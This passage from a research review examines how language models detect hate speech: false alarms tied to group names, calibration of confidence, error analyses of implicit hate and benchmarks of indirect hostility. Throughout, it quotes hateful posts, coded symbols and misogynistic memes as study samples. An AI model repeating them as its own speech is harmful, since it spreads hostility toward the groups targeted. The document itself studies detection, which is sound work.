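Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless posts that mention a vulnerable group or a sensitive topic. Their example from Latent Hatred is the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". It reports a crime against black women and expresses no hostility towards them, but it names a group alongside words such as "vandals" and "target". The harmless ToxiGen posts they quote lack this combination. One is about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century, and another is about the relief of confiding in someone.

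Older classifiers had a similar weakness. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on moderation rules, cites earlier findings that trained classifiers raised more false alarms on harmless text containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish".

Still, Zhang and colleagues support their explanation by comparing datasets that differ in more than their use of group names. For instance, ToxiGen's posts are machine-written, and some of Latent Hatred's harmless tweets may have doubtful labels. A stronger test would keep a sentence fixed and change only the group named.

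*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences that includes 421 templates with identical versions for seven groups. GLM seemed oversensitive to mentions of black people, flagging 10.4% of the harmless sentences about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for black people shrank to 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about black people were on reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups.

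This test compares groups with one another, so it can't detect a tendency to flag every group equally. But any such tendency must be fairly weak on these sentences. Every model's accuracy, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was at least 95.3%, so none flagged more than about 9% of the harmless sentences.

Changing the group had a clearer effect on missed hate. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Hy4 also began to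 miss more hate against immigrants, giving as its reason that the definition didn't list them. Many of these sentences are openly hostile, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for implicit hate.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) also finds that models judge comments more or less severely depending on the group targeted. Its statistical model estimates an adjustment in severity for each language model and targeted group. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant, and Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target.

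False alarms may depend on sensitive topics as well as groups. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked GPT-4o whether harmless posts from three datasets were toxic. It flagged 6% to 8% of posts without offensive terms and 36% to 73% of posts with them. The second range overstates the error, because a post can be rude enough to count as toxic without being hateful. Posts without offensive terms are more like the harmless posts in tests of implicit hate, and there were so many of them that they still made up a large share of the false alarms.

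Wang and colleagues looked for topics that models associated with their false alarms. They asked three models to imagine who had written a short comment and in what situation, then compared the scenes for comments a model had wrongly flagged with those for comments it had correctly passed. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the scenes for flagged comments, while race made little difference. An imagined scene may not reflect how a model classified the comment, so the researchers also changed the stated author and setting of 5,000 harmless comments. Attributing a comment to a Republican in a political discussion, instead of to "someone" discussing "something", raised the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 2.1% for GPT-3.5, from 5.6% to 6.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.6% to 0.8% for GPT-4.

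These effects are real but far too small to explain false-alarm rates of 50% or more on Latent Hatred. However, the comments came from news sites, and a short prefix is a weaker cue than a whole post about race or religion.

### The same tests on newer models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) comes closest to repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The benchmark combines balanced samples from seven safety datasets, including 200 ToxiGen posts that human raters scored as clearly toxic or clearly benign. Each model had to answer A to flag a post or B to leave it. The table gives the ToxiGen results for six open-weight models.

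| Model | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% |

Newer models than those Zhang and colleagues tested also miss hate and raise false alarms, even on a dataset where the earlier models raised few false alarms. Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged a post about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools".

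Some of these errors may come from a bias toward one of the two answer letters. Hu swapped the meanings of A and B for four of the models on three of the other datasets. On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the swap cut Llama 3.1's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33%. Gemma and OLMo changed from mostly flagging too much to mostly flagging too little, or the reverse, in four of their six tests. Rewording the instructions had this effect in only one of 12 tests. Hu didn't try the swap on ToxiGen, so the 94% could be partly due to the answer format. The format may also have affected Mixtral's results with Zhang and colleagues' A-or-B prompt.

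Other recent models are more likely to miss hate than to raise false alarms. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ToxiGen posts about six groups. With no examples, it caught only 42% of the hateful posts but correctly passed 98% of the harmless ones. It caught 51% of the hateful posts with examples and 59% with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 had caught over 92% of the hateful ToxiGen posts in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different samples and prompts, so the figures don't show that Gemini is worse at recognising hate.

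Across Hu's seven datasets combined, GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. GPT-5 made both kinds of error in *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian posts. It wrongly flagged neutral metaphors. GPT-5 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 both averaged an F1 of 84 on explicit hate, but neither scored above 6 on implicit hate.

Oversensitivity is therefore not a general trait of prompted models. How far safety training contributes to it in particular models is a separate question.

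### False alarms when hate is rare

On most platforms, hate makes up a much smaller share of posts than in Zhang and colleagues' balanced samples, which lowers precision. If p is the share of hateful posts, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

Precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

GPT-3.5 with the A-or-B prompt had a recall of 0.758 and a false-alarm rate of 0.323. The table applies these rates to 10,000 posts.

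| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,790 | 1,613 | 70% |
| 10% | 758 | 2,904 | 21% |
| 1% | 76 | 3,195 | 2.3% |

If 10% of posts were hateful, about one flag in five would be correct, and if 1% were, about one in 43. For half of the flags to be correct at the 1% rate, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of harmless posts while still catching the same share of hateful ones.

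The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same, but the false-alarm rate would probably be lower on an ordinary platform. The harmless tweets in Latent Hatred share hate groups' vocabulary, whereas most everyday posts don't mention a protected group. The estimate is therefore more realistic for a forum where people often argue about race and immigration than for a whole social network.

Accuracy is also misleading when hate is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline that used GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o to find hate among widely shared posts on the social network Bluesky. On 133 hand-labelled posts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 97.7%. Only three of those posts were hateful. GPT-4o caught one of them and wrongly flagged a satire of Islamophobia. A system that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. Three hateful posts are too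 few to estimate recall.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Errors would do less harm if a model were unsure when it was wrong, because a platform could then send the doubtful posts to human moderators. Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of confidence:

- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a percentage with its answer, such as "Yes, 80%".
- **Agreement:** the researchers run the model several times with different prompts or examples. If four of five runs return "hateful", the confidence is 80%.
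- **Token probability:** a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, known as a token. The researchers read off the probability of the answer, such as "Yes", and average it over several runs.

To see whether these measures separate right answers from wrong ones, they calculated the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

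| Model | Measure | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Stated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | Agreement | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | Token probability | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | Stated | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | Agreement | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | Token probability | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral | Stated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
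| Mixtral | Agreement | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mixtral | Token probability | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

No confidence measure scores above 0.67 on Latent Hatred, although an appendix to the study gives 0.71 for Mixtral's token probability. The scores are low mainly because each measure stays within a narrow range whether the model is right or wrong.

Stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%. The model may partly have been imitating the six examples in the prompt, which had stated confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%. A stated figure also includes only the digits the model produced and omits the probabilities it computed for the alternatives, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) explains.

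Agreement between runs has few possible values, since five runs with two answer options can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0. Most posts got the same answer every time, including many that the model got wrong. Raising the number of runs from 3 to 13 improved the AUC, but token probability still had a higher AUC.

Token probabilities can take any value, which helps explain their higher AUC, but they cluster. Llama 2's were mostly above 0.9 and Mixtral's mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. On Latent Hatred, the ranges for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible readings of tweets with disputed labels, and low confidence should not be expected on those.

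### Calibration and the ranking of errors

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a moderator can't use its confidence to find the mistakes.

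On Latent Hatred, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.054, because the model usually stated 70% to 80% confidence, which happened to be close to its accuracy. On ToxiGen, the model was right far more often, but its stated confidence hardly changed, so the error rose to 0.144. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good calibration in these tests depends mostly on whether a dataset's difficulty happens to match a model's usual confidence.

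Hu found that all six newer open-weight models were overconfident and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, helped. It divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant, which the researcher chooses using labelled data. For Qwen2.5 32B the best constant was 5.9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 69%. Scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't change the verdicts or the ranking of answers by confidence, so it doesn't help a platform choose which posts to review.

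Even without the correction, ranking items by confidence was useful on Hu's seven datasets. When Qwen2.5 32B handled only the half of the items it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Token probability ranked errors best, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. These datasets are an easier test than Latent Hatred because most of the items aren't implicit hate and the ToxiGen set leaves out posts with middling toxicity ratings.

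Wang and Song's results on HateCheck are also better than those on Latent Hatred. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.93 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek, but 0.78 for MiniMax, whose stated confidence was at least 90% for 84% of its errors. Confidence was no lower for errors about women than for errors about other groups, so reviewing low-confidence answers wouldn't remove the gap for women.

Posts that people disagree on are harder to identify. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether low confidence from GPT-5.4 Nano could pick out the quarter of comments that annotators disagreed on most. They used 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset that keeps each annotator's rating. The AUC was 0.61 for the model's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement across ten runs. Another method gave five copies of the model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting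 free expression, and compared both their verdicts and their reasons. Its AUC was 0.72.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model may be more confident about posts on which people disagree more. If a platform sent only low-confidence posts to its moderators, they could then miss contested posts such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language.

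## Error analyses of the knowledge and inference that hateful readings require

Counting a model's misses and false alarms doesn't explain them, so researchers also read the posts it got wrong and sort them by what a person would need to know or infer to understand them. Some posts require a fact about history, politics or slang. Many also require multi-hop inference, which means reaching a conclusion through several linked steps, each needing its own fact or assumption.

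### One post, step by step

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, give the example "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea." Bubble tea is a milky drink with dark balls of tapioca, known as pearls, at the bottom. The post may allude to enslaved Africans whom crews threw overboard during the Atlantic slave trade. Wang and colleagues don't spell out the steps, but a reader could arrive at the hateful meaning like this:

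1. Slave ships crossed the Atlantic, and their crews threw people overboard.
2. The dark pearls at the bottom of the cup stand for bodies on the ocean floor.
3. Comparing those deaths to a sweet drink makes a joke of them.
4. The victims were African, so the target of the joke is black people.
5. Mocking the mass killing of a racial group disparages that group, so the post is hateful.

The post names no group and contains no hostile word, so detecting the hate depends on the first step, connecting the post to the slave trade. A model that misses this connection can't identify what the pearls stand for, which deaths are being mocked, or who the target is. The post then reads as an odd comparison between an ocean and a drink, and the model will probably call it harmless, however well it reasons from there.

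A reader who has a different fact in mind can also read the post differently. Wang and colleagues mention a second possible allusion, to capitalists who dumped milk during the Great Depression. In that reading, the milk in the tea matters, the pearls don't, and the post attacks no protected group. They don't report how any model labelled the post, so the example illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how often models fail in this way.

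Other posts require less background knowledge. "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields" names its target, and its link to slavery is so familiar that Wang and colleagues class it as "shallow". "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" requires no knowledge of history, but the reader has to work out that the praise is sarcastic.

Small error rates can add up along a chain. As an illustration, suppose that a post takes four steps, that a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting all four right is

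0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. With five steps, it is 59%.

These figures don't predict a model's recall. In practice the steps are rarely independent, since a model that recalls the slave trade is also more likely to identify what the pearls stand for. A model trained on text that explains the joke may not need the chain of steps, and one that gets a step wrong can still give the right label for another reason.

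### What a trained classifier missed

In the best-known error analysis, from 2021, ElSherief and colleagues randomly sampled 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier, BERT with augmented training data, had labelled harmless. They sorted the tweets by the feature that seemed to cause the error.

| Feature | Share of misses | Example | What a reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity framing | 25% | "three Muslims convicted" | The writer uses a crime report to cast Muslims as criminals |
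| Discourse relations | 19% | "I like him and he's white" | "And" suggests that the writer likes him because he is white |
| Idiom and colloquial speech | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" | "Game" means a field in which white men excel and others don't |
| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW | The letters stand for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" | The invitation is insincere and mocks a supposed plan to replace white people |
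| Common sense | 11% | "POC need us and not the other way around" | People often regard a dependant as inferior to a provider, so the tweet ranks people of colour below white people |
| Metaphor | 7% | "a visual look at a mongrel future" | "Mongrel", a word for a dog of mixed breed, refers to people of mixed race |

The shares add up to 109% because some tweets have more than one feature.

Coded symbols are the clearest case of a missing fact. For example, antisemites put triple parentheses around a word such as "they" to show that it refers to Jews. A glossary of these symbols would help, but tweets that use them make up only 15% of the misses. "I like him and he's white" contains only familiar words, and the difficulty is in working out how its two halves relate.

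Entity framing, the largest class, raises a different problem, because a model that sees only the text can lack the information that makes a post hostile. "Three Muslims convicted" could be a headline in any newspaper, but it is hostile here because of who posted it and what else that account posts. Flattering descriptions can also be hateful, as when a tweet calls a Nazi soldier "super cool".

ElSherief and colleagues also counted misses by category of hate. The classifier missed 36% of incitement tweets, 30% of those expressing white grievance and 23% of those with stereotypes. It missed only 12% of the inferiority tweets, 9% of the ironic ones and 6% of the threats.

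The three categories with the fewest misses are those that ElSherief and colleagues had enlarged, so the result doesn't show that BERT understood irony. They warn that the tweets they found with an earlier classifier may be easier to classify, and that posts from other datasets can contain giveaways.

Four years later, Cheremetiev and colleagues also blamed a lack of background knowledge for some of the hateful tweets that their trained models missed. One such tweet claims that "the alt-right is being proven right about nationalism", and they say that understanding it requires knowing what the alt-right is. But the reader also has to infer that the writer agrees with the alt-right and that the nationalism in question is white nationalism.

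The 2021 percentages describe a classifier trained on more than 10,000 tweets labelled for hate. A chat model was trained on far more text and is more likely to interpret #WPWW correctly, but it wasn't trained on the dataset's labels, which can count a bare headline about Muslims as hate. The same analysis of a prompted model could therefore produce very different percentages.

### Error analyses of prompted models

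Fewer analyses cover prompted models, and they differ on how much knowledge matters. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 errors and found only two that required social or political knowledge to avoid, but the models' task was to name the kind of hate, not to detect a hidden attack.

Persian tweets may demand more knowledge. In *ParsHate*, where GPT-5 scored very low on implicit hate, 48% of the implicitly hateful tweets rely on cultural or historical references. The three native speakers who labelled the data agreed less on these references than on any other type of implicit hate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.43 for the references and 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language. The annotators disagreed about the references mainly because they didn't all recognise the same political or historical allusions.

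Researchers also repeatedly report that models read figurative language too literally. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o frequently misread hateful metaphors. The same weakness affects the detection of sarcasm unrelated to hate. In an example from *Commander-GPT* (2025), a model prompted to reason step by step failed to detect the sarcasm in "the pa welcome center is hopping today". Detecting it requires knowing that such places are usually quiet and recognizing the contrast.

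### Misogyny and the unstated assumption

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, went further and had models write out the hidden reasoning behind a message. They used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which a warrant is the often unstated assumption that connects a claim to the reason for it. For instance, telling a woman that she wouldn't understand a match could be a personal insult, but it is misogynistic if the warrant is that women don't understand sport.

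The team used 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, which one of the researchers had collected, and 2,409 English posts, nearly all from SBIC. Every message was misogynous, and the researchers chose or filtered them to avoid slurs. They gave the messages to two small chat models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Some prompts asked only whether a message was misogynous, while others also asked for the implied assumption, or for the claim and its warrant. The table shows the percentage of messages that each model labelled misogynous.

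| Prompt | Llama, Italian | Llama, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, no examples | 58.8 | 60.9 | 5.0 | 31.9 |
| Verdict only, with examples | 73.8 | 71.9 | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| Assumption and verdict, with examples | 48.0 | 61.6 | 46.1 | 68.5 |
| Warrant and verdict, with examples | 72.5 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |

Asking for the hidden reasoning seems to have helped Mistral and hurt Llama, but neither result is clear. The data contained no harmless messages, so the test can't detect false alarms, and Mistral may only have become more likely to answer "misogynous".

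Llama's scores have other problems. Muti and colleagues counted refusals as "not misogynous", and Llama often refused in English because of its safeguards. If they had counted refusals as correct, its English score with the assumption prompt would have been 91.3 instead of 61.6. Llama never refused in Italian, but there it mostly ignored the request for an assumption and gave only a verdict. Its fall from 73.8 to 48.0 is therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning hurts.

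Muti and colleagues manually checked 300 explanations, 150 of Llama's warrants in Italian and 150 of Mistral's assumptions in English. They accepted 35% of the Italian explanations and about half of the English ones. The results had looked better on BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the embeddings of words in two texts. The English explanations scored 0.82 out of 1 for similarity to explanations written by people.

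Correct labels often came with wrong explanations. In English, 37% of them did. Muti and colleagues write that all of the correct labels in Italian did, but this appears to conflict with their statement that 32% of the Italian warrants led to a correct label.

In the table, Llama labelled 72.5% of the Italian messages correctly with the warrant prompt. If the sample was typical, at most 35% of the messages had a correct explanation. As a rough estimate, then, at least 37.5% of the messages had the right label but a wrong explanation, which is just over half of those labelled correctly.

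The researchers sorted the errors into seven classes. The counts are out of 150 messages in each language.

| Error | Italian | English | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | 42 | 34 | The model found nothing about women in a joke by a bus driver whose bus had hit an ex |
| Sarcasm or irony | 2 | 26 | A husband jokingly calls his wife a "sandwich making machine", and the model saw only a remark about one couple |
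| Person not recognised | 17 | 0 | A comment compares a singer with "Pozzi", a porn actress |
| Figurative language | 14 | 1 | A comment says that people will fight over a stuffed animal, and the model concluded that men argue easily |
| Opposite intention | 12 | 9 | For "good girls don't get raped", the model wrote that women control whether they are raped |
| Wrong translation | 10 | – | The model took a comment about a "midnight" whine to be about witches |
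| Right explanation, wrong label | 3 | 4 | The model wrote that people judge women by their looks, then called the post harmless |

Missing facts about people account for 17 of the 100 Italian errors and none of the 74 English ones. Muti and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since few English posts refer to a particular person. The share of errors due to missing knowledge therefore depends on which posts researchers collect as well as the model.

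"Wrong inference" is by far the largest class, but it includes every error that fitted nowhere else or had no evident reason, so it can't be used to count failures of reasoning. Some of the other judgements are also debatable. For example, the statement that women control whether they are raped is false, but "good girls don't get raped" arguably implies exactly that. The model may have identified the hostile claim and failed only to attribute it clearly to the writer.

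Muti and colleagues also examined 50 messages in each language that Llama labelled correctly without reasoning but incorrectly when prompted to reason. One Italian comment calls someone a happy, anorexic liar. Llama labelled it not misogynous on the grounds that anorexia affects both men and women. Anorexia does affect both, but the comment uses the feminine form "anoressica", so its target is a woman. In other cases too, the model treated an attack on women as a remark about people in general. Because the researchers selected only messages that Llama got wrong after reasoning, these cases don't show how often reasoning causes errors.

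### The same problems in memes

Memes require a model to interpret an image along with the text. In one, the caption "someone added to much soap to the dishwasher again" accompanies a picture of a person covered in suds, and "dishwasher" means a woman. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o took the caption for a complaint about a household appliance. The paper attributes the error to a gap in the model's knowledge of slang.

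Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, tested two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same meme. One described the meme as a light-hearted joke about soap. The other correctly called it hateful because it reduced a person to a machine, but did not mention women. Both versions were trained on the same memes, but the second version's training also included a written policy on types of attack and rewarded confident answers when they were right.

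The literal version may therefore have had the knowledge needed to interpret the joke but failed to apply it. GPT-4o could have failed for the same reason, since a model can give the same literal answer whether or not it has learned the slang.

The successful version still made errors. Mei and colleagues divide them into two kinds but don't give counts. Some memes needed several steps of reasoning. The caption "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" mocks a person as intellectually disabled, but to recognize this the model has to connect a nonsensical sentence to a stereotype, and the stereotype to a protected group. Other memes needed outside knowledge or a link to a wider debate, such as one that uses the September 11 attacks to argue against immigration.

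A model can also label hate speech correctly but explain it wrongly. Sun and colleagues built a system in which models argue for and against labeling content as hate speech before GPT-4o decides. It correctly flagged a meme about Muslims and camels but explained that the meme portrayed Muslims as backward. According to the researchers, the meme insinuated bestiality.

### Unknown facts, unused facts and failed inference

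"The model lacks knowledge" can describe three different failures, each of which would lead a model to call the bubble tea post harmless.

| Failure | What happens with the bubble tea post | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the fact | It has no information about people thrown from slave ships | Ask about the fact directly, without showing the post |
| The model knows the fact but doesn't retrieve it | It can describe those deaths when asked, but treats the post as a remark about a drink | Compare its answer to the direct question with its explanation of the post |
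| The model has the facts but doesn't combine them | It mentions the slave trade and the pearls, but sees no mockery | Put the facts in the prompt and check whether the verdict is still wrong |

A model that lacks a fact needs new information, while one that has the fact but fails to retrieve it may need only a better prompt. Neither remedy will help a model that has the facts available but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

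Llama's error on the Italian comment about Moana Pozzi was at least partly a misreading. The comment says that Pozzi was better and didn't sing, but that "the job was the same". Llama described her as the better singer. Muti and colleagues suggest that Llama would probably have recognised the insult if it had had information about who Pozzi was. But they don't report asking it who she was, so it may have had this information and failed to connect it to the comment.

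Software that looks up facts for a model can also retrieve the wrong ones. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* gives the example of a tweet about Donald Trump seeking visas for foreign workers. A program that matches names to encyclopaedia entries matched "trump" to the playing card and returned a definition of trump suits.

The model's error on the comment with "anoressica" is closer to a failure to combine facts. The word's feminine ending was in the text, and the model's statement about anorexia was true, but the model drew the wrong conclusion. Its errors on the seven messages it explained correctly but labeled wrongly are similar, except that it may also have applied a narrower definition of misogyny than the researchers did.

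Even people can find it hard to tell which kind of information a post requires. Wang and colleagues had three experienced content moderators sort posts from four datasets into those with an obvious meaning, those that depend on a reference to a person, place or event, and those that depend on missing context. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.62 and 0.70, even though the team had trained them and chosen the three most accurate of five candidates.

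Deciding why a model failed is harder still, because different causes can produce the same label. A system that Wang and colleagues built missed the hateful post "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities". They suggest that positive words such as "enjoy" led it to a harmless reading. It might equally have failed to connect "camp" with the camps in which regimes have imprisoned minorities. Or it might have made that connection but rated a holiday camp as more likely, which is reasonable for a sentence with no context.

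Researchers also usually examine only the errors, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. ElSherief and colleagues found coded symbols in 15% of the hateful tweets that BERT missed, but they give no figures for the ones it caught. If symbols also appeared in 15% of those, they made no difference to BERT's chance of success. If they appeared in only 5%, tweets with symbols were harder to catch, though perhaps because of something else those tweets had in common.

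A model's own explanation doesn't establish why it missed a hateful tweet, since Muti and colleagues found many correct labels paired with wrong explanations. Changing one thing in the tweet and running the model again gives better evidence. For example, a researcher could replace #WPWW with "white pride world wide" and leave the rest of the tweet alone. If the model flagged only the second version, the hashtag was probably why it missed the first.

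## Tests that make the hostility less direct

Several research teams have measured how detection changes as hateful language becomes less direct. Some teams sort existing posts by how indirect they are, and others express the same hostile view in several ways.

### A score for implicitness

*ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines implicitness as the distance between a sentence's literal meaning and the meaning the speaker intends. The distance is small for "You are talking too loudly" and larger for "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" if the speaker wants someone to be quiet.

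The team trained a small model to score this distance, using 56,290 pairs that each match an implicit sentence with an explicit version. One pair matches "I am pretty glad I was born white" with "White people are superior". About 92% of the pairs come from hate speech datasets. The model scores a sentence in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the sentence into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Two learned matrices turn that list into two shorter ones, which are meant to represent the literal and the intended meaning.
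3. A third matrix converts the second list so that it can be compared with the first.
4. The score is I = 1 − cos(s, p), where s and p are the two lists. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 to 2.

Training adjusts the encoder and the matrices to reduce this penalty:

Loss = max(0, 0.5 − (I of the implicit sentence − I of the explicit sentence))

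If the implicit sentence scores 0.9 and the explicit one 0.7, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero once the difference reaches 0.5. A second loss brings the intended-meaning lists of matching sentences closer together than those of unrelated sentences.

The implicit sentence got the higher score in 95% of the pairs held back from training. The team also tested the score on everyday topics, such as asking a roommate to move out, with four sentences per topic ranked from explicit to implicit. Across ten topics, the scores ordered 53 of the 60 possible pairs of sentences correctly, about as well as people did.

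Wang and colleagues then divided hateful posts from three datasets into eight bands by score. They asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B whether each post was "toxic, harmful, or otherwise inappropriate", and ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation tool. On ToxiGen and DynaHate, all three systems caught fewer posts as the score rose, and very few in the highest bands. Accuracy also fell overall on the third dataset, which contains mostly implicit messages, but both language models improved in the top band. This improvement means little because that band is full of near-copies, such as sentences that differ only in whether they contain "clearly", "surely" or "indeed".

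All the posts were hateful, so "accuracy" here means recall. The results can't show whether a model that caught more indirect hate also flagged more harmless posts.

The score is also an imperfect measure. The model that produces it was trained on pairs that included posts from all three test datasets, so the score may partly reflect what those datasets label as implicit. The implicit training sentences were also much longer than the explicit ones, averaging 110 characters against 67, so the model could have learned to associate length with implicitness. Some high-scoring posts may not be hateful. One group of near-identical posts contains the argument that a woman should be allowed to wear what she wants because "the western world" values freedom. This may be a jab at Muslims or a plain defence of women's rights.

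Even so, the score may help explain why GPT-3.5 did so much better on ToxiGen than on Latent Hatred. ToxiGen has a low average score, although its creators meant it to be implicit.

### Hostile conclusions from reasonable-sounding premises

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) covers hostility that takes the form of a calm argument. It has 4,745 such items about 28 target groups. Each item is based on a five-part argument, but only the first two parts appear in the text.

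| Part | Stated in the text? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Yes | Groups that increase crime harm the community |
| Claim about a group | Yes | This group increases crime in our town |
| Intermediate conclusion | No | This group harms our community |
| Rule | No | If something causes harm, it should be controlled |
| Final conclusion | No | This group should be expelled |

To get from the first two parts to the last, a reader needs multi-hop inference, as with the bubble tea post.

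Each basic "soft" item has two vaguer versions and a "hard" counterpart, the original hateful post from a public dataset. In one set, the hard post is "worried about her headscarf? i would have torched it!" The basic soft version says that public institutions often ban clothing linked to a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The next version replaces "Muslim women" with "women of that faith". The vaguest begins with a disclaimer about respecting personal beliefs and ends, "Maybe there's a reason secular societies keep pushing back against this particular ideology."

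The table shows the percentage of items that models flagged as hateful. The safety models are small models built for moderation.

| Model | Hard | Basic soft | Group named indirectly | Hostility also veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three encoders, average | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Three safety models, average | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
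| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (safety model) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |

The general-purpose models caught far more soft hate than the encoders, which were trained on older hate speech datasets. Encoders usually do better on Latent Hatred, but in this test they had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels.

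The way Su and colleagues selected the posts exaggerates the drop from hard to soft. They kept a hard post only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and about half of the tested models seem to have been among those detectors. They kept a soft item only if two other hate classifiers did not flag it. This objection applies less to the further drop between the soft versions.

The main test contains no harmless text, but Su and colleagues also ran three models on a mix of soft hate and harmless arguments with the same structure. The harmless arguments reach a friendly conclusion, for example that people should welcome the group.

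| Model | Accuracy on the mixture | Macro F1 on the mixture | Macro F1 on Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 72.6 | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.7 |

All three models' scores on the mixture fit a balanced sample whose hateful half is the vaguest version. If the sample was built that way, GPT-5 mini flagged about 5% of the harmless arguments, gpt-oss-20b less than 1% and DeepSeek none. Over 90% of each model's flags would then be correct, and nearly all the errors would be missed hate. However, the harmless arguments are easy cases because they favour welcoming a group. An argument that criticises a religious practice or an immigration policy without attacking the people involved would be harder to classify.

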